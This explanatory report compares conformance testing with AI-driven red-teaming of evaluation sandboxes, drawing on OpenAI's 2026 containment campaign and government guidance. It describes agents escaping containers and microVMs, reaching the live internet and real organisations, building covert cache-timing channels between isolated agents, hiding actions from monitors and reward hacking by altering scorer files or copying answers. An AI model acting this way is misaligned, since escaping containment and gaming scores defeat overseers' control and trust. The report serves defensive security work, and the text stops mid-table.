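# Red-teaming evaluation sandboxes with frontier AI models before they are used to test AI systems

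## What an evaluation sandbox must guarantee and how it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act on a computer by running commands, writing files, installing programs and opening web pages. Developers and public bodies, such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, test agents before release. Some tests measure abilities that would do harm outside the laboratory, such as breaking into computer systems. The tests take place in an evaluation environment, which consists of everything the tested system runs in and everything that scores it. The sandbox is the isolated part of that environment, where the system's code and commands run.

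An evaluation sandbox can have flaws like any other software. One way to find them is red-teaming, or deliberately attacking the system, and capable AI models can now do this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of the environments in which it trains and tests new models. People disagree about how much such an attack should count compared with an ordinary inspection against written rules.

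### Why the tests run in isolation

Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains why there is more reason to sandbox an AI agent. The commands come directly from the system being tested, and evaluators find it hard to predict which tools it will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

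Evaluators also switch off safeguards. A model in public use refuses many harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others. Both can hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI (2026) therefore tested hacking ability without the production classifiers, on models with reduced refusals, to estimate the most the models could do. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" variants of its models, which lack certain guardrails. Models still in development may reach the sandbox before their safety training is complete.

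*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, covers tests in which agents have access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or in which evaluators have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. Preventing harm in these tests depends mostly on the environment, whereas in public use it depends on several safeguards together. The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox works only if the system obeys it, and nobody has yet established that it will.

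### The parts of a typical environment

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for such tests, both the model and the controlling software run outside it, and Inspect sends in each command the model requests. AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox), and control of the network. Most of the parts described here serve one of these three.

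Commands run first in a **container**, a closed-off space within an operating system that has its own files and list of running programs. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes a research environment that gave each run a separate container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The container should keep one run from reading or changing the files of another run or of the host. But it shares the host's kernel, which is the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in the container reach the host. A misconfiguration, meaning a setting that differs from what the designers intended, can do the same. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* names excessive privileges as a common case and notes that misconfigurations arise easily in test software that people put together in a hurry.

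A **virtual machine** imitates a whole computer in software, with its own kernel, and is meant to contain the system if the container fails. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models break out of containers. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that got out was still on an isolated computer. However, much open-source agent software uses only plain containers, for speed and compatibility.

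The **network filter** controls which connections may leave the sandbox and where they may go. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility of what a model did on the network. How strict the filter can be depends on the test. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. It tightened its controls after agents in a small number of runs used that access against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

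Many programming tasks need extra software, which programmers normally download from public registries. A **package proxy** fetches that software for the sandbox and keeps copies, so the container never has to contact a registry directly. The proxy needs its own outside connection, which makes it part of the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker) in such a proxy.

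**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens the tested system uses to identify itself to the proxy and other services. They should give each run only the access its task requires. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

The **task files** contain the instructions and the material to work on. They should include everything the task needs and nothing that gives the answer away. If something is missing, the agent may look for it outside the sandbox. OpenAI's technical report describes a spreadsheet task that relied on linked documents the agent could not open, and the agent responded by trying to reach the internet through the package proxy.

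The **scorer** turns the result into a score, and should give no credit for work the system has not done. Many security tests use a "flag", a secret string that the system should be able to read only after it has succeeded. Marchand and colleagues put the flag in the virtual machine, outside the container, and their scorer accepts only an exact match.

**Logs** record commands, network requests and, in some set-ups, the model's written reasoning. They should keep a breach from going unnoticed, which works only if the tested system cannot alter the logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises keeping records out of the agent's reach. According to the piece, guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 lists four places to monitor: the model, the software that runs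 the test, the host and the network.

### Containment and scoring integrity

Together, these parts must guarantee containment and scoring integrity. Containment means that a tested system cannot reach anything outside the permitted boundary. Scoring integrity means that a system can get a high score only by doing the task.

To see how each can fail, suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a model repairs faulty programs. It builds a bug-repair environment consisting of a container inside a virtual machine, a folder with a broken program, a package proxy, and a scorer that runs twenty tests on the repaired program and counts the passes.

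Suppose a task asks an AI system to repair a program, but someone forgot to include a data file that the program needs. The system finds an open route to the laboratory's own file server, copies the file from there and repairs the program properly. Its score is legitimate, but the sandbox has failed to contain it.

Now suppose the file is in place, but the folder still holds the program's version history, including a human programmer's repair from last year. The system copies that repair and passes all twenty tests without leaving the sandbox. The laboratory will interpret the score as skill at repairing programs, although the system only had to search a folder.

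OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists finding answers in version history among the simple forms of reward hacking, in which an agent completes a task in an unintended way to get a higher score or to get it more easily. Marchand and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Task validity means that a system can solve the test if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the success signal correctly shows that the system completed the task. In the version history example, the scorer counted correctly, but the test lacked task validity because an agent could solve it without the ability being measured.

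Strict scoring does not remove this problem. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag, two of which used default login details in the virtual machine. The scorer correctly accepted these results because the models had read the flag, but they had not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. The team closed these routes and looks for new ones by reading the transcripts of successful escapes.

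Scorers for the same test can also differ. In ExploitGym, agents must exploit a flaw in software to obtain a flag. The published scoring code also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. According to OpenAI, its internal version left out that check, which makes it easier to score well by getting the flag another way.

The two guarantees can fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their sandbox to find the solutions to ExploitGym, so a weakness in containment gave them a way to cheat.

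### Two ways to check the same sandbox

Conformance testing checks an environment against written requirements, item by item. Adversarial validation attacks the environment to find flaws before anyone uses it. Here, an AI model, called the attacking model, carries out the attack.

In this invented example, a laboratory checks the bug-repair environment both ways. An inspector with access to the settings checks it against the laboratory's five written requirements. Separately, an attacking model gets the same command line that the system under test will have, two days of computing time and two goals: send a message to an outside server, and obtain full marks while the program is still broken. The results are as follows.

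| Requirement | What the inspector finds | What the attacking model achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The container may connect only to the package proxy | In force | Sends a message outside, because the proxy also forwards requests that have nothing to do with packages |
| Programs in the container have no administrator rights on the virtual machine | In force | Tries to obtain them and fails |
| The expected answers are stored outside the container | In force | Never sees the answers, but gets full marks by altering the file from which the scorer reads the test results |
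| Credentials expire after one hour | Not in force: they last thirty days | Nothing |
| Logs go to a separate machine, which keeps them for ninety days | Not in force: the machine keeps them for one day | Nothing |

The message gets out even though the rule on connections is in force. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that the proxy would only fetch packages, and an inspector who checks the rule as written has no reason to question that assumption. Similarly, the laboratory hid the answers well, but the attacking model did not need them.

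The inspector does better on credentials and logs. A model told to escape has no reason to report long-lived credentials or a short log history, because the credentials opened no new route during a two-day attack and a short log history never helps anyone escape. Both still matter after a breach, when operators have to shut the intruder out and reconstruct what happened.

So the inspector checks whether a rule is in force, while the attacking model tests whether it can reach the forbidden goal anyway. What the attack finds can also give the inspector more to check. Now that the laboratory knows about the proxy, for example, it can require the proxy to refuse everything except packages from an approved list, and an inspector can check that setting. The failed attempt to gain administrator rights is harder to interpret. There may be no way to gain them, or a stronger model, or the same model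 with a third day, might have found one.

OpenAI gives its attacking models similar goals. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. Because such an attack may succeed, it needs a second barrier around it, such as the sandbox within a sandbox that Marchand and colleagues built. Adversarial validation tests the environment rather than the models, so it does not plant known flaws as their benchmark does.

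### Who decides, and what they disagree about

Someone still has to weigh the findings and decide whether the tests can go ahead. Accreditation is a responsible body's formal decision that an environment is fit for a stated use. The use has to be stated because the same environment can suit one test and not another. The bug-repair environment, for example, might be fit for testing a small model with its refusals intact but unfit for testing hacking ability with the refusals switched off.

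Some organisations already do something close to this internally. AISI says that its senior responsible owners and technical leads make decisions case by case. OpenAI uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. In an October 2026 statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that red-teaming with large amounts of computing had become part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. In both organisations, the people who approve the environment work for the body that runs the tests. An outside accreditor would have to know which evidence to ask for, and there are three views on that.

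One view is that attacks by the most capable models available should decide whether an environment is fit for use, because the tested systems will look for goals they can reach and will not confine themselves to the written rules. Another is that conformance to a written specification should decide, because anyone can repeat the check and it shows gaps even if no attacker has exploited them. A third is that neither check is enough alone, and an environment also needs safeguards, such as live monitoring, that still work when both checks miss something.

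Four questions divide them:

- How many flaws do models find when someone tells them to look, and how serious are these flaws?
- Does the attacking model represent the systems that will later run in the environment, which may be more capable or have different training?
- What does it prove when an attack finds nothing?
- Can an attack replace conformance testing in accreditation, or only add to it?

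## The case for attacking the environment with the strongest available models

Supporters of attacking sandboxes with the strongest available models argue that a sandbox has to hold a system that can read code, look for weaknesses and keep trying after a failure, so the most important test is whether a system with those abilities can get out. They add that models can search far more software than a human team can, and that a checklist covers only the flaws its writers thought of. If an attack succeeds, they consider the environment unfit for use, no matter how many written requirements it meets.

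OpenAI comes closest to this position, although its safety cases also draw on other evidence. It defines its containment standard by the result required. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the company says it must always be able to stop a frontier model from gaining unauthorised and arbitrary access to the live internet.

### Testing a boundary against the abilities it must hold

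*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a small test of this kind. Dinaburg works at the security firm Trail of Bits, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He told the model to escape from the virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox, and it escaped three times. It first used recently disclosed flaws in his computer's kernel. After he fully updated the machine, it used flaws that were public but had not yet reached the people who prepare updates, or that nobody had classed as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model found several zero-days.

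The model worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg mainly had to restart the computer when it froze. Three escapes from one machine are too few to show how often such attempts succeed. But the second escape is evidence for attacking a sandbox rather than relying on a checklist. The model got out even though the machine's software was up to date, as one of the most common rules in computer security requires.

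Expert opinion about a design can leave the same gap. On 1 July 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, told a conference that microVMs were the clear winners for isolating agents. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of its parts removed so that it starts quickly. According to the technology news site The Stack, he preferred them to containers and to gVisor, a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel. In October, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped from microVMs. Bhardwaj may still have ranked the options correctly, since microVMs can have a flaw and still be stronger than the alternatives. However, OpenAI could not tell from his ranking whether microVMs would contain its own models.

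Supporters also argue that attacks by the strongest models keep pace with the systems the sandbox will be used to test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, and that this will let its safeguards grow with the models' abilities. Unlike a written requirement, which stays the same until someone revises it, an attack becomes harder to withstand whenever the laboratory reruns it with a better model. This helps only if the laboratory keeps replacing the attacking model.

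### Searching more code than people can

A separate OpenAI project illustrates how widely models can search. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the company set groups of agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel in mid-October. One group narrowed the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code to the roughly 7% that matters for security and that users with few rights can reach. A second group searched that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents took 30 hours to test the list in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of the flaws.

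The project produced working attacks on 948 distinct flaws, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Using the model cost about $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI said the search turned up thousands of candidates, too many for its researchers to sort by hand. In a sample of 166 attacks, the agents used ten techniques that were new to both the researchers and the outside kernel specialists they consulted.

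Kernel flaws matter for sandboxes because containers share the host's kernel. But the target machines in this project ran an ordinary desktop system, and a container can block some of the routes open to a desktop user, so not all of the 948 flaws would necessarily provide a way out of a sandbox. People also had to check the agents' claims. In an early run, reviewers found that 20 of 200 reported successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned. The project shows that models can search quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show how much people would have missed, because no human team searched the same code under the same conditions.

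### Flaws that nobody thought to list

A written requirement can cover only what its writers foresaw. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, gives the example of a firewall rule that blocks one route while an overlooked connection leaves another open. The author argues that a capable and persistent agent may find such a route. Security teams already employ people to attack their systems because human attackers also rarely follow a single path.

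The package proxy in the invented bug-repair environment had this type of flaw because it forwarded more than packages. Supporters of attacking the environment say that longer lists cannot fully solve this problem, because each new rule depends on its own assumptions about how the parts work together. An attacker can discover that one of those assumptions is false without knowing beforehand what they are.

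### How OpenAI set up its containment campaign

OpenAI applied these ideas on a large scale in the campaign it described on 23 October 2026. In September, one of its research models had used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the company strengthened its defences during the pause and tested them by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

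The defences surround what OpenAI calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a large store of saved and indexed web pages that lets agents practise browsing without accessing a live site. The agents still have browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with authorised agents.

The offline world still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The alternative is an air gap, or physical separation from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited by Lowyat.NET, says this would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI therefore had to find out whether agents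 could misuse the remaining connections.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI built isolated copies of the research infrastructure for the attacks. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that these copies had extra monitoring and automatic checks. A copy protects the live system if an attack succeeds, but it also limits what the attack can find, since a setting changed only on the live system will not appear in the copy.

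The attacking models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and an internal frontier model. To favour the attacker, OpenAI supplied the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and documents about possible vulnerabilities. If a defence holds against an attacker who has read its source code, it should also hold against an equally able attacker who has not.

The agents worked in parallel and cooperated in teams. Their three goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal boundary and contact isolated agents, all of which concern containment. Tom's Hardware and Diario TI mention no goal of getting a high score without doing the task, so the campaign leaves scoring integrity largely untested. It bears on scoring only indirectly, because an agent that can message another could also send it answers.

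OpenAI also ran tests that assumed its inner defences had already failed. In these, an agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the reach of the monitors and in full control of the host machine, and tried to get onto the live internet. Without such tests, a weak outer layer can go unnoticed behind a strong inner one, because no attacker gets far enough to try it.

The whole campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to InternetUA, OpenAI cautioned that this figure indicates the scale of the testing and does not directly determine the number of problems found.

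### What the agents found

In several experiments, agents combined software flaws to escape microVMs and run code on the host, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). The related fixes listed by Diario TI include one for Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside microVMs. The Kata flaw gave a user in the container full control inside the virtual machine but, according to the public notice, no known access to the host. An inspector who assessed that flaw alone might reasonably rate it as limited, but an agent could look for a second flaw to combine with it.

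The Kata project published its notice in February 2026, months before the September pause, and Diario TI concludes that some of this work had started well before then. Not every fix connected with the campaign can therefore be attributed to the autumn attacks.

**Paths to the internet.** The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training infrastructure limited internet access. In one experiment, an agent used a connection that the firewall permitted to reach a restricted login service, then made that service fetch something from an outside address. The firewall had applied its rule correctly, but the service behind it was vulnerable, as with the invented package proxy. Other tests found weaknesses in logging and monitoring services, which operators would need in order to notice an escape.

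DIGIT reports flaws in "almost every" service but does not give the number of services. Four flawed services out of five would be a different result from forty out of forty-one, although both would be serious because a single open route can defeat the boundary.

Agents in separate microVMs on the same host exchanged invented secrets although they had no network connection and no shared file they could write to. They used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the virtual machines shared. One agent's activity affected how quickly the other could read data, and the agents used these timing differences to send the message. Agents found three more hidden channels, which involved shared storage, competition for processor time and a store of security certificates in the offline world.

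Security researchers already knew about such channels. In a 2017 conference paper cited by Tom's Hardware, researchers sent data through the cache between two virtual machines at Amazon, fast enough for a remote login session. OpenAI added evidence that agents can build such a channel on request and work out the encoding. Most of the channels in its tests were slow and hard to exploit. They would be of little use for moving large files, but a short secret, such as a password or the answer to a task, needs very little capacity.

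The same exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression library that Google developed and that widely used web software includes. An attacker without a user account could run code on an affected system by sending it harmful compressed data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security vulnerability, but had not released a new version. An inspector who compared the installed version with the latest release would have found nothing wrong. Dinaburg's second escape got past the rule on updates in the same way.

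Of the four classes, the Brotli flaw has the best outside confirmation. The project released fixed versions on 21 October. The same day, the makers of Node.js, a common platform for web applications, released their own updates and rated the flaw high severity. A day later, researchers at the security company Imperva reported that they had used the flaw to run code on an official Node.js system.

### What the agents found unaided and what OpenAI pointed them to

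All of these results came from agents that OpenAI had explicitly told to look for vulnerabilities. In the September incident, by contrast, a model found a way out during an ordinary search task.

The amount of further help varied. Tom's Hardware describes the source code, configuration details and documents as part of the general set-up, whereas DIGIT reports that agents received source code and documentation in some cases. Neither article links this material to particular virtual-machine escapes or internet paths, so it is unclear how many of those flaws the agents would have found from inside the sandbox with only the tools a system under test normally has.

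OpenAI's help to the agents is clearer in the tests of hidden channels. In most of them, OpenAI either pointed the agents to a channel or gave them a method for encoding the message. *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (凤凰网, 2026) describes one test in which the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses. They used the list to build a channel, agreed on an encoding and exchanged information. The article warns against treating the results as proof that AI systems decided to conspire unprompted.

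If someone at OpenAI named a channel in advance, the test cannot show that models discover flaws nobody had listed. It can still show that a model can exploit the channel, which a reviewer who knew about cache timing could only have suspected. The virtual-machine escapes and the Brotli flaw are better evidence of discovery, because the campaign found vulnerabilities that OpenAI says were previously unknown.

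Supporters would add that giving the attacking model help, such as access to source code, is appropriate when the aim is to repair the boundary. If an agent finds a weakness using the source code, a later model might find the same weakness without it. The developer gains nothing by making the attacker use its budget to work out how the system is built. This reasoning justifies generous help in a search for flaws, but it does not justify using the results to predict what a model would do during an ordinary test.

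### The fixes and the return to training

OpenAI responded with software patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. It worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby (the open-source project behind Docker), so some of the repairs also protect other organisations that use this software. For the hidden channels, it added monitoring checks for signs that models are trying to collaborate. These checks don't close the channels, which is difficult to do as long as virtual machines share a processor.

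On 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, the company resumed internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Frontier training and most evaluation now run without live internet access. OpenAI says it will keep this policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

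Diario TI, citing the magazine *Interesting Engineering*, reports that agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. Supporters can take this as a sign that repairs were working, since a steady rate of discovery would have given no reason to stop the attack. The decline may also mean that the agents had found all the flaws they were capable of finding. OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that are unknown today.

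### OpenAI's account of its own environment

OpenAI built the defences, chose the attacking models, wrote their goals, judged the results and decided to resume training. It published its main account more than three weeks after training resumed, so the public could not weigh the evidence beforehand. Diario TI points out that the post is the company's own technical account and no substitute for a full independent audit. Public notices and software repairs support parts of the account, but they cannot show how well the whole system works.

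The detailed articles by Tom's Hardware, DIGIT and Diario TI don't say how many flaws the agents found or estimate how many they missed. OpenAI could easily have counted the flaws found, but estimating the number missed would have taken a separate test. For example, it could have planted known flaws in the copies and counted how many the agents reported, or had a second team search independently and compared the two lists. The articles show that the agents were productive, but readers can't judge how thorough they were without such an estimate.

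On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that their pilot review of some of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

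Further reviews will follow, although containment is not their main subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first phase of a programme that OpenAI announced in November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The article does not say that any of the four will repeat the attack on the sandboxes.

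### From one campaign to continuous attacks

The October campaign followed a plan that OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development* on 18 August. OpenAI said it was investing in automation so that its own models could continuously test its boundaries with simulated attacks. It was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing access rights. These changes can create new flaws as well as remove old ones, which is a practical reason to repeat an attack after the first repairs.

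On 29 September, OpenAI issued guidelines advising other developers to attack sandboxes repeatedly with checkpoints from frontier training runs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, so a developer can test the sandbox's boundary against the same model being trained inside it, without waiting for the finished version. The guidelines make this subject to a safety analysis, since an unfinished model may lack the training that would make it safe to use in an attack. They also recommend attacking every service the model could reach during training, including the store of saved web pages.

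By 18 November, OpenAI was describing the attacks as continuous. Teams of its strongest models pursue the same three goals as in October, now against a system that combines restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around the whole computing cluster. A single campaign would become outdated with the next model or infrastructure change. Continuous attacks reduce that problem but make it harder to tie a formal decision to particular evidence. An accreditor would need to know which model had attacked which version of the environment, and when.

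### Practice at other organisations

OpenAI's campaign has few published counterparts. Anthropic has disclosed three failures in which its Claude models reached the public internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and Engadget mentions reports of misbehaving agents at Google. But neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a campaign in which it used its own models to attack its evaluation environments. Either company may do so privately, so the lack of publications is only weak evidence that neither does.

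Among outside firms, Dinaburg's test at Trail of Bits is the closest match, because he attacked a sandbox he would otherwise have used himself. But his target was a single researcher's machine, without the proxies, login services and monitoring systems that surround a large laboratory's tests. The review by METR and Redwood Research covered a laboratory's internal systems, but The Indian Express does not report whether people or AI models found the flaws.

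The evidence for this view comes mostly from OpenAI, which has unusual access to its own strongest models and a lot of computing power. A smaller evaluation firm might have neither the source code of the services it rents nor early access to a model as capable as the one it will test. Dinaburg needed only one computer and preview access, which suggests that a useful attack can be much smaller than OpenAI's. But he attacked only one virtual machine, and a firm with a budget similar to his would have to choose which parts of a larger environment to leave untested.

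## The case for testing against a written specification

Proponents of testing against a written specification argue that most sandbox failures come from ordinary misconfiguration. Somebody leaves a network route open, grants too many permissions or forgets to remove a password. An inspector with a checklist can find such mistakes without a frontier model, so a firm that cannot afford to attack its whole environment can still check the settings.

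Supporters of testing against a written specification also want results that do not depend on who runs the test. The result of an attack varies with the attacking model, its budget and some luck, so two firms could attack the same sandbox and disagree about whether it is safe. If the specification requires credentials to expire after one hour, two inspectors should agree on whether they do, and an outside auditor can repeat the check without access to an unreleased model. Established assurance schemes work similarly. Under the Common Criteria, for example, independent laboratories assess security products against published requirements.

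### How often configuration is to blame

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, applies the first argument to the July 2026 incident. The author believes that many sandboxes are poorly built and lack common network protections, and that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. Coder sells software for running development environments and AI agents, so the author has a commercial interest in this view. The article gives no count of badly built sandboxes. The incident is also an awkward example, because OpenAI's models used a zero-day in the package proxy, which a check of the settings would not have revealed.

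Other incidents fit the argument better. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that OpenAI ran with the evaluation firm Irregular. The model was told it was offline, but the environment could reach the public internet. The target's invented name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site as if it were part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own security tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party environments. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario.

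An inspector could have found that problem before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. The opinion piece in TechRadar by Mitiga's co-founder attributes Anthropic's open connection to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, the kind of error a shared written requirement should prevent. These cases show that simple mistakes cause real incidents, but not what proportion of all sandbox failures such mistakes cause.

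### What the Australian guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of AI systems' hacking ability, such as chief information security officers. The guidance also applies when an organisation tests an AI system before using it in cyber defence, but it excludes production environments, where agents do real work. ASD's companion publication, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers the wider risks of building and running agents.

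The guidance concerns what ASD calls an AI testing harness, which includes the technical controls as well as the monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that people use to manage and constrain an AI system during a test. A strong virtual machine would therefore not be enough if operators had no way to stop a run.

The first key action on ASD's list is threat modelling, in which an organisation works out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. An inspector can check that a threat model exists, that it covers every tool and connection, and that someone has reviewed it since the last change, but must use judgment to decide whether it overlooks a form of misuse. A mistake in the threat model affects the rest of the specification, because a laboratory writes its requirements to address the threats it has identified.

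Permissions need both kinds of assessment. Someone must first decide which rights the task requires. In the hypothetical bug-repair environment, for example, the agent needs to change the faulty program but not the scorer's results file. Once the laboratory has a list of approved rights, an inspector can compare it with the rights the agent actually has and record a pass or a fail.

Short-lived credentials are easier to test. ASD's key actions set no time limit, so the laboratory has to choose one. Suppose it requires that credentials expire after one hour and that operators can revoke them within five minutes. The inspector tries one credential after an hour, then revokes another and measures how long the services continue to accept it. The second test matters because a service may store an earlier approval and keep using it after the operator has revoked the credential.

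Shutdown tests also have a clear result. ASD wants operators to be able to isolate systems or stop testing when needed. An inspector can start a harmless agent, ask an operator to stop it, and record when its last process ends and its last connection closes. The test does not establish when an operator should order a shutdown. Strange requests may be the start of an escape or an unusual way of doing the task, and operators have to decide before they know which.

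Monitoring is the hardest item to grade pass or fail. An inspector can run a command in the sandbox, check that it appears in the log and confirm that the agent's account cannot delete the entry. Establishing that a reviewer would recognise harmful behaviour among thousands of harmless commands is much harder. A partial solution is a canary, a decoy that reveals when an agent has gone beyond its intended bounds. The inspector can touch the decoy and see whether an alert arrives, but an agent that never touches a decoy will not trigger that alert.

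AISI decided not to resume its highest-risk cyber tests until it had introduced real-time monitoring, tightened internet controls, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. An inspector could confirm that the monitoring and internet controls are in place, but would have to judge whether the new designs are good enough.

### More specific American guidance, and who could audit it

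Canaries also feature in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the standards institute NIST. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

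Most of the practices deal with incidents, but the first covers the environment itself. It recommends a strict allowlist, which blocks every network destination not on the list, and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. It also recommends single-use infrastructure and limits on which agents can communicate. Many items carry a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so auditors can match them to checks they already know.

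The agencies recommend both the allowlist and the single-use infrastructure "where possible", so two laboratories with very different networks could both claim to follow the guidance. For every inspector to reach the same verdict, a specification would have to remove this qualification or require written approval for each exception.

The agencies consider a check of settings insufficient and want people and AI systems to attack the controls before use. They would allow AI attackers only where actions outside their instructions could not harm critical systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also recommend checking that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts an agent after an incident. Those checks would be well suited to a conformance test. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*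 describes a further step that depends on judgment, in which leaders review a structured risk assessment and decide whether they are satisfied.

A shared list can also leave every laboratory that copies it with the same gaps. Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the four places the agencies say to monitor leave out identities and access tokens, which agents use to act on other services. If he is right, a laboratory could monitor all four and still fail to detect the misuse of a valid token.

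Outside auditors would need something firmer than voluntary guidance. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The non-profit CREST has launched a standard with requirements that can be independently assessed, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. CREST uses this standard to accredit companies that test the security of AI systems, not to certify individual sandboxes.

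Governments are also moving in this direction. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan for a regulator that would enforce security controls throughout development and require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. The government had not published draft legislation when it announced the plan on 10 November. Kervin's *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (2026) reports that in December Canada gained federal recommendations on restricting agents' access.

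### Scoring the strength of a sandbox

Two environments can both have a network filter, but one filter may be much harder to get past. The agent sandbox taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review, is meant to measure this difference. Coder's chief executive promotes it in TechRadar as close to a standard definition of "sandboxed", and contrasts it with broader frameworks that list threats or guide an organisation's risk management but don't score individual sandboxes.

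The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers:

1. Compute isolation separates the agent's programs from the host.
2. Resource limits stop it from using up processing power, memory, disk space or time.
3. The file system boundary controls what it can read, write or delete.
4. The network boundary controls what it can communicate with.
5. Credential management keeps passwords and other secrets from it.
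6. Action governance restricts destructive or unauthorised operations.
7. Observability lets people see what it did, when and why.

An assessor gives each layer a strength score from 0 to 4 and a separate score from 0 to 3 for how fine-grained the control is. For the network, the strength scale works roughly as follows.

| Score | Kind of enforcement | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent can open any connection |
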